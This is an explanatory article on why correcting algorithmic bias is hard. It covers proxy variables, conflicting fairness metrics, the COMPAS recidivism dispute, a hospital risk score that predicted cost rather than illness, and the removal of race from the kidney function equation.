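# Why correcting algorithmic bias is harder than it looks

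## What bias in an algorithm is, and how people try to remove it

Algorithmic bias occurs when a decision system systematically treats groups of people differently, or makes mistakes about some groups more often than others, in a way that is unfair by some stated measure. Most of these systems produce scores, which hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, police forces to decide where to patrol, banks to decide whom to lend to, welfare offices to pick claims to investigate, and employers to sort applicants. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or nationality on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

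Algorithmic bias gained wide public attention in 2016 through *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Scholars had been studying the subject for longer. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1996 scheme by Friedman and Nissenbaum that distinguished bias inherited from institutions, bias from technical constraints and bias that emerges in use. Researchers have since developed many methods of debiasing, meaning any change to data, model or decision rule that aims to reduce a measured bias. Birhane is sceptical of these methods and cites work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents words, where debiasing mostly hid the bias without removing it.

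### From past records to a score

Suppose a tax office cannot check every return but has records of the returns its staff audited in earlier years. Each record contains inputs (income, occupation, deductions, postcode) and a result, which is whether the auditor found an error. Engineers train a model to predict that result, called the target. Training searches for a rule that turns each return's inputs into a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers fitting the recorded results as closely as possible.

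According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, the ideal rule is in effect a lookup table that would give, for every combination of inputs, how often returns with that combination contain errors. No office has enough records to fill the table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so learning methods approximate it. The office then picks a threshold and audits every return that scores above it. The best threshold is one half if a needless audit and a missed error cost the same, and higher if needless audits cost more.

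Bias can enter before any of this, through the sample. The office knows the results only for returns that somebody chose to audit. If past auditors focused on market traders and largely ignored dentists, the records contain many traders' errors and few dentists'. The same textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of Street Bump, a Boston project that located potholes using the sensors in residents' smartphones. It collected less data from poorer districts and those with many elderly people, where fewer residents owned smartphones. A small group also supplies fewer examples to learn from, and an overall error rate of 5 percent can hide a much higher rate for that group.

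Bias is more serious when it enters through the target, the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict, than through the inputs. *Introduction* points out that a distorted target always distorts the predictions, while a distorted input may not. A tax office that cares about evasion but trains on "errors that auditors found" gets a prediction of what auditors find. Similarly, employers who want good workers train on managers' reviews, and courts that worry about crime have data only on arrests.

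Inputs can cause bias when the same fact means different things in different groups. Several technology companies once tried to block fake accounts by looking for uncommon names. This works fairly well in a culture where most people share a small number of names, but where unique names are normal, a popular name may be a stronger sign of a fake account.

The last step is how people use the score. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge threw out a plea deal of one year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and gave him two years in state prison after looking at his COMPAS results. Tim Brennan, one of the score's creators, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. ProPublica reports that the judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that term originally if he hadn't had the score.

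### Deleting the protected attribute

The obvious remedy, removing race or sex from the inputs, fails because other inputs can be proxies, meaning they carry information about race or sex. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes from Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this remedy the "folk theory" of fair machine learning.

Suppose a firm trains a model on its managers' past decisions about who may take a management course. The managers accepted 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and each group's rate was the same in the north and south of the city. In group A, 90 applicants live in the north and 10 in the south, while in group B, 10 live in the north and 90 in the south. An engineer deletes the group column from the training data but leaves the postcode. The managers had accepted 57 of the 100 northerners (54 from A, 3 from B) and 33 of the 100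 southerners (6 from A, 27 from B), so the model scores every northerner at 0.57 and every southerner at 0.33, even though the managers ignored postcodes. The average score is about 0.55 in group A and 0.35 in group B, so deleting the column has narrowed the gap between the groups from 30 points to about 19. But if the firm admits everyone who scores above 0.5, it will accept 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

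Real datasets have many such columns. A visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but the many weak correlations in a whole browsing history add up to an accurate guess. Once the remaining inputs identify the group well enough, training without the protected attribute yields essentially the same function as training with it. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company that predicted income from DNA would end up using ancestry, because ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States.

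Deleting the proxies too is rarely attractive, because many of them are also relevant to the prediction. The age at which someone began to program reflects experience as well as gender stereotypes. COMPAS did not ask about race, but Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build such a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said.

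Removing race from a model can itself cause harm. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5 percent. A model that used age and body mass index but not race put a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15 percent, too low for screening, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2 percent. Overall, the race-blind model would have denied screening to nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who stood to benefit, and recommended it to about 9 percent of White patients for whom it was not worthwhile.

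### Measuring unfairness, and why the measures conflict

Judging whether a score is biased requires counting its mistakes, usually with a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the system predicted and what turned out to be true. Suppose the tax office scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and half the returns in group A contain an error, compared with a fifth of those in group B. In both groups, the office catches 80 percent of the faulty returns, and 80 percent of the returns it flags are faulty. These equal rates make the system look even-handed. The counts are as follows.

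| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, error (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, no error (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, error (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no error (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

From these counts one can compute quite different measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it divides by what | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | People with the outcome, by the whole group | 50% | 20% |
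| Selection rate | People flagged, by the whole group | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, by people without the outcome | 20% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, by people flagged | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, by the whole group | 10% | 4% |
| False negative rate | People missed, by people with the outcome | 20% | 20% |

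Three of these measures have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, but give three different results. An honest taxpayer in group A is four times as likely to face an audit as one in group B. Yet an auditor is equally likely to find an error in a flagged file from either group.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 20/50, or 0.4. Under US employment guidance, a value below 0.8 is a warning sign, but that rule concerns selection for something desirable. When people are selected for an audit, the group with the low ratio is better off.

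No cleverer model would have avoided the gap in false positive rates. Alexandra Chouldechova, then at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the reason in a single equation. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes it, the false positive rate (FPR) depends on the base rate p, the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who were flagged rightly, or one minus the false discovery rate:

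FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate can be calculated from the other quantities. If p is the share of a group with the outcome, and FNR is the share of those people the algorithm misses, then the correctly flagged make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. When 80 percent of flags are correct (a PPV of 0.8), there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, so multiplying by 0.25 gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate, p/(1 − p) × 0.25 × (1 − FNR). For group A, where p is 0.5, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B, where p is 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ.

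The office could still make the two false positive rates equal by raising group B's to 20 percent or lowering group A's to 5 percent. Raising group B's rate would mean flagging 160 honest people along with 160 faulty returns, so only half of the flags in group B would be right. Lowering group A's rate would allow only 25 wrong flags. If 80 percent of flags must still be right, the office could then make only 100 correct flags in group A, and would miss 400 of the 500 faulty returns.

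Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before any threshold is applied. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that about 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. They also wanted people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies whether the scores come from software or from human judges.

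The conflict comes up often in practice because ordinary training, even without a fairness measure, tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated in every group. Where base rates differ, those scores also lead to unequal error rates. Someone then has to decide which inequality is worse, as officials in Amsterdam did when they tried to build a fair model of welfare fraud.

### The COMPAS dispute

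ProPublica obtained COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them in deciding whom to release before trial, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as a flag. It reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest had been flagged, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. The rate among white defendants was 23.5 percent, or 349 of 1,488. The opposite error was more common among white defendants, with 48 percent of white reoffenders rated low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

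Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, which now trades as equivant, analysed the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that COMPAS
satisfies predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values. ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants went on to be arrested. But the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and Chouldechova's equation shows that with different base rates, predictive parity leads to unequal error rates. ProPublica reported this result by the end of 2016 in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right.

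That is correct as arithmetic, but it leaves open which measure should count. One argument for Northpointe's measure comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who observe that if a score of 7 meant one risk for Black defendants and another for white defendants, a judge would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently, which a fair score should prevent. An argument for ProPublica's is that the false positive rate describes what happens to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Before any adjustment, the odds of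 being flagged were 2.6 times as high for a Black defendant who did not reoffend as for a white one. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and severity of charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

Critics and defenders of COMPAS both used new arrests to measure reoffending, because nobody has a record of new offences. Chouldechova noted that, in the FBI figures of the time, American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend, and if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, every measure in the dispute is inaccurate.

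In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute a 2017 argument by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that meeting the common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety, since a constrained model predicts less accurately. They argue that accuracy in predicting arrests is the wrong measure. Using causal methods on the COMPAS data, they find that predictive models of this type amplify the racial bias already in the records, and that fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy in predicting violent crime, which they consider the outcome that matters. They also say that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. That seems right, but the same gap in the data prevents anyone from showing that the true rates are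 equal. Their argument weakens the claim that fairness must reduce public safety, but it does not estimate the size of any reduction.

### Three places to intervene

Developers who want to reduce a disparity can change the training data, the training procedure or the decision threshold.

The best-known change to the data is reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others. In the example of the management course, managers had accepted 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, or 45 percent overall. Suppose each accepted applicant counts as 1.5 people in B and 0.75 in A, and each refused applicant counts as about 0.79 in B and 1.375 in A. The weighted acceptance rate is then 45 percent in both groups. It is also 45 percent in both the north and the south, so the postcode no longer predicts acceptance and stops working as a proxy. This works well if the original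 gap came from the managers' prejudice. If the gap came from a real difference in who had the required experience, the same weights would remove accurate information from the data. It is impossible to tell from the records alone which explanation is correct.

Developers can add a constraint to the training procedure, so that it searches for the rule with the fewest errors among those that keep, say, groups' false negative rates within two percentage points of each other. A variant called adversarial training adds a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the first model's outputs, and trains the first to make that prediction fail. Either method can satisfy its constraint by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone, which Birhane's entry describes as a frequent result. One proposed alternative, "leveling up", sets a minimum standard that every group must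 reach.

The threshold is the easiest thing to change, because the model can stay as it is. Setting a lower threshold for one group than for the other can equalise selection rates or error rates. Chouldechova thought this might sometimes be the best approach for scores like COMPAS. She calculated that if the groups instead had equal positive predictive values and equal false positive rates, the score would have missed around 70 percent of Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28 percent.

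Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about diabetes screening. With a single risk threshold of 1.5 percent, screening misses 1.7 percent of White patients who have the disease and fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients who do. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for White patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7 percent. But some White patients would then take a test that isn't worthwhile for them, and some Asian patients with a 2 percent risk would go without a test that is worthwhile.

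The two cases differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A needless test and a missed disease both harm the patient, so there is a best threshold for that patient, and moving away from it does harm. With bail, a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative harms a possible victim. No threshold is best for both, so people who disagree about where to set it are disagreeing about whose losses matter more. A threshold that depends on race also, on its face, treats people unequally based on a protected attribute.

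### Black boxes and feedback loops

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, sometimes because they are secret. Northpointe, for example, gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Outsiders had to guess at the rest, and a 2018 article in *Science Advances* described the risk score as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading because most of the 137 items measured a defendant's needs and played no part in the risk score.

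A model may also be open to inspection but have too many interacting parameters for anyone to understand it by reading them. Some software estimates how much each input contributed to a given score. However, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments by Slack and colleagues on reoffending data, in which two popular tools of this kind, SHAP and LIME, could be "fairwashed", or made to give innocent explanations for a biased model. Overall selection rates can mislead too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and the selection rates look equal. How much an auditor can find out depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, as hiring tools have shown.

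In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data or the people it later judges. The tax office's audits this year become its training records next year. If it audits mostly traders, it will find mostly traders' errors, and the next model will rate traders as riskier still, however many errors dentists make. Decisions can also bring about the outcome the system predicted. Defendants who stay in jail before trial are more likely to be convicted, and *Introduction* cites research that used the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to show that detention itself causes this. A risk score that kept people in jail would therefore help produce convictions, and would look accurate when checked against them.

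## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should have a place. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they try to predict each patient's needs for the coming year from the previous year's records.

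In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores of this kind at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent information to the patient's primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, the score was Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

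The score used insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer deliberately excluded race.

Outsiders who study a commercial score usually have to guess how it works. Obermeyer's team worked with the hospital and had the scores, the inputs and the target, and could link them to patients' medical records and insurance claims for the year being predicted. They had no contact with the developer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Their main sample was 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 insured patients who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

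### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that a blood pressure gap of this size implies a 7.6 percent difference in mortality, and the HbA1c gap a 30 percent difference.

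Some common fairness checks would have missed this. The developer trained the model to predict total medical spending, and its predictions were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Optum later defended the model by saying it was highly predictive of cost, as intended.

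Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2, so an even-handed score would have selected more of them than this one did. A comparison of selection rates would have made the score appear to favour Black patients, because it placed about 4.5 percent of them above the 97th percentile, against 2.8 percent of White patients. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above that threshold.

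The bias came from a gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

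An invented example shows how such a gap affects selection. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and are equally ill. In each group, 20 patients have six chronic illnesses, 50 have five, 100 have four, and the rest have fewer. Care costs $2,000 per illness in group A and 30 percent less, $1,400, in group B. The hospital has 190 places and a model that predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

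| Illnesses | Patients in each group | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 20 | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| Five | 50 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Four | 100 | $8,000 | $5,600 |

If the hospital picks the patients with the highest predicted costs, it takes all 170 people in group A with four or more illnesses, but only the 20 people in group B who have six. Ranking patients by illness would have given each group 95 places. At any given score, patients in group B are about 1.43 times as ill as patients in group A. More data or a better learning method cannot fix this, because the cost predictions are already perfect.

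Leaving group membership out of the inputs may not help either. If the model's only input were the number of illnesses, it would predict the average cost of $1,700 per illness for everyone, and its ranking would be fair. But if the developer added last year's spending, the model could distinguish the two groups, so it would predict cost more accurately but select patients less fairly. The real score's inputs included detailed past costs.

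Everyone in the hospital's sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain why less money went to Black patients than to equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and to patients' relationships with doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance are central to racial differences in spending in the wider US population. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap.

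### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and excluding race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

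| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more than their accuracy did, and the Black share almost doubled between the first model and the last. Some hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The programmes work mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore arguably a better target than total cost even for a hospital whose only aim is to save money, and it selects more Black patients.

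The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, came from a simulation rather than from any of these models. The simulation swapped a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the 46.5 percent to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which overstates what a new target achieved. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no model could have had in advance. It also moved only Black patients up, although some White patients below the cut-off were presumably sicker than people above it. The 26.7 percent from the retrained model is a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

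Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, 26.9 percent would have been Black.

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

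This correction went better than many others, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. The researchers needed inside access to compare the target with patients' health, and they had it. A better target already existed in the same records, so nobody had to collect new data, whereas both sides in the COMPAS dispute had only arrests to rely on. People also largely agreed on the hospital program's aim, since few would defend giving a place to a healthier patient over a sicker one.

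The developer was also willing to help, and the collaboration began before the study was published. After publication, New York's financial and health regulators told Optum's parent company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

The 84 percent reduction comes from stored data. When the study appeared, the researchers and the developer were still planning to include the improvements in a future version, and nobody had yet shown that patients fared better. A count of illnesses also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. Using it as the target still relies on the original assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, but some very sick people may gain little from extra appointments.

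When cost is the only target available, choosing inputs carefully can help. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained simple and complex models to predict cost, using data that Obermeyer's team released. They found that leaving out some inputs can make a score more accurate and more equitable, as in the invented example, where removing past spending restored a fair ranking. Obermeyer and colleagues had claimed in their guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). The 2023 finding qualifies that claim, because although some bias will usually remain, its size can depend heavily on the inputs.

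### Records of illness are biased too

One objection to the new target is that a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a model trained on diabetes diagnoses. It can predict diagnoses accurately and still underestimate everyone's risk of having the disease, with the largest errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

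If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true difference at equal scores was larger than 26.3 percent. The objection therefore does not justify the cost-based score, but a model trained on recorded conditions would probably still select too few Black patients. The blood tests and blood pressure readings in the original study are a partial check because they do not depend on a diagnosis. But doctors decide who gets tested, so people who stay away from clinics may be missing from those data too.

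To measure what medical records miss, researchers need test results from people whom no doctor chose to test. UK Biobank, a large British research project, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the blood results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19 percent had no record of the condition. The figure was 32 percent for chronic kidney disease and 62 percent for anaemia. A single abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and doctors may reasonably leave a borderline result unrecorded. But even after two abnormal results for anaemia at least 90 days apart, only 24 percent of patients had a diagnosis or treatment on record within a year.

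Jeong and colleagues then trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, and used each to choose 10 percent of the people without a diagnosis for testing. Depending on the disease, the models trained on diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer people with abnormal values than those trained on blood results. For diabetes, the whole difference was among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of the undiagnosed cases in this group, compared with 89 percent for the model trained on blood results. But to find 89 percent, the second model selected 74 percent of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3 percent of those selected had values in the diabetes range.

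Anaemia records were more complete for non-white participants. Among participants with low haemoglobin, 57 percent of non-white participants already had a record of the condition, compared with 36 percent of white participants. Non-white participants were also diagnosed faster afterwards, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. The group with more undiagnosed illness is therefore not always the one people would expect.

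Blood tests are also imperfect measures of illness. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that HbA1c runs higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. This may explain part of their diabetes result and part of the HbA1c gap in the American study, but not the gap in blood pressure. UK Biobank participants are also healthier and less deprived than the British population, and the pattern could differ in the United States, where access to care is more unequal. The findings support replacing cost with illness, but they also show that developers should check the new target against measurements that don't depend on doctors' decisions. Even partial measurements help, since adding people with abnormal blood results to the recorded cases recovered some of the loss.

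### Cost-based scores since 2019

Impact Pro was typical of its industry. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used health-risk models and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. PBS reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the Impact Pro study, found it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the problem in models trained on a nationally representative US survey, and reduced it with simple debiasing methods.

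More recent work suggests that hospitals still choose patients this way, though it does not establish how many do. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* states that cost data are still often used to identify high-risk patients. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) look for bias in the data developers use to build healthcare algorithms, an area where the researchers see few substantial efforts so far. Their measure, AEquity, uses a learning curve, which tracks how a model's performance changes as it gets more examples.

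The scores Medicare uses to adjust payments for patients' risk also predict cost. According to Penn LDI's *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model*, supporters of a proposed AI replacement called Franklin say it is three times more accurate than the current system at predicting costs over one year. Predicting cost makes more sense here because the scores are used to set payments, not to choose patients for extra care. But payments based on past spending will tend to be too low for patients who received less care than they needed.

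Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that companies should run basic audits, including a check for "parity of predictions", before a product reaches patients. Impact Pro would have passed such a check if auditors had compared its predictions with cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought it represented the real goal.

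## Taking race out of the kidney function formula

The commercial hospital score left race out but was still biased because it predicted the wrong thing. By contrast, until 2021 the versions of the kidney function formula used in the United States raised the result for Black patients. The formula is short and public, so anyone could work out how much race changed an estimate. People disagreed about what would happen if race were removed, because doctors use the same estimate to decide who joins the transplant waiting list, who gets certain cancer drugs and who may enter a clinical trial.

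### How the 2009 equation worked

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Clinics can measure it directly by giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024) explains that a rate above 60 counts as chronic kidney disease only if there are other signs of damage, and that a rate below 30 counts as advanced disease. At 20, a patient can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant.

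Creatinine also depends on muscle, diet and some medicines. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. A formula fitted without race would have put their kidney function too low, so the developers added a multiplier. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), the multiplier was 1.210 in an equation called MDRD, first published in 1999, and 1.159 in its successor, CKD-EPI. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 version of CKD-EPI is:

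eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The "e" stands for "estimated". The negative exponent makes the estimate fall as creatinine rises, and the age term lowers it by 0.7 percent for each year of age.

The developers of the 1999 equation attributed the difference in creatinine to greater muscle mass in Black people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception. If so, the difference still needs an explanation. The data also had weaknesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that some of the original studies included few Black patients. The equation also sorted everyone into two categories, whatever their ancestry.

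The multiplier of 1.159 mattered most near a cut-off. The transplant list required an estimate of 20 or less, so a Black patient whose estimate was 18 before multiplication did not qualify, because the recorded figure was 20.9. The patient had to wait until the estimate before multiplication fell to 17.3. If a patient's estimate is falling by 1.5 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes almost two years. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they would have reached the transplant threshold sooner without the multiplier. It also found that the common estimates matched directly measured kidney function poorly.

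### Refitting the equation

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared the alternatives over ten months, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The simplest option was to keep the 2009 equation and delete the multiplier. The task force instead recommended a new equation that Lesley Inker and colleagues had fitted without race. Refitting changes the other numbers in the formula as well, because a single curve now has to fit everybody. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the full equation, which for the same man reduces to:

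eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The table applies each option to a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5. It also gives the equations' median errors relative to measured GFR, as reported in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021). A positive error means the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Estimate if Black | Estimate if not Black | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
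|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 20.8 | 17.9 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 17.9 | 17.9 | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted | 19.2 | 19.2 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, as its critics said, but deleting the race multiplier alone would have made it underestimate their function by almost twice as much. The 2021 equation, which was refitted without race, somewhat underestimates kidney function in Black patients and somewhat overestimates it in everyone else. The typical error is about as large as before for Black patients and larger for other patients. The new equation uses the same calculation for patients of every race, but it is no more accurate overall.

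These group errors are small compared with the errors for individuals. Inker's team counted an estimate as acceptable if it fell within 30 percent of the measured value, and at least 85 percent of estimates did under every equation. For a patient with a measured rate of 60, any estimate from 42 to 78 would be acceptable.

*CYSTATIN C* reports that Europe's laboratory federation, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This option, shown in the middle row of the table, has the largest error for Black patients.

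A blood test for cystatin C would avoid much of this conflict. The kidneys filter this protein as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle, diet or race. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the 2021 equations that combine it with creatinine are more accurate and have smaller differences between Black and other patients. However, smoking, inflammation, obesity, thyroid problems and steroid drugs all affect the result. The task force wanted doctors to use the test more, especially to confirm an estimate, but for immediate use it chose the creatinine equation, which every American laboratory could adopt.

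### One number, many decisions

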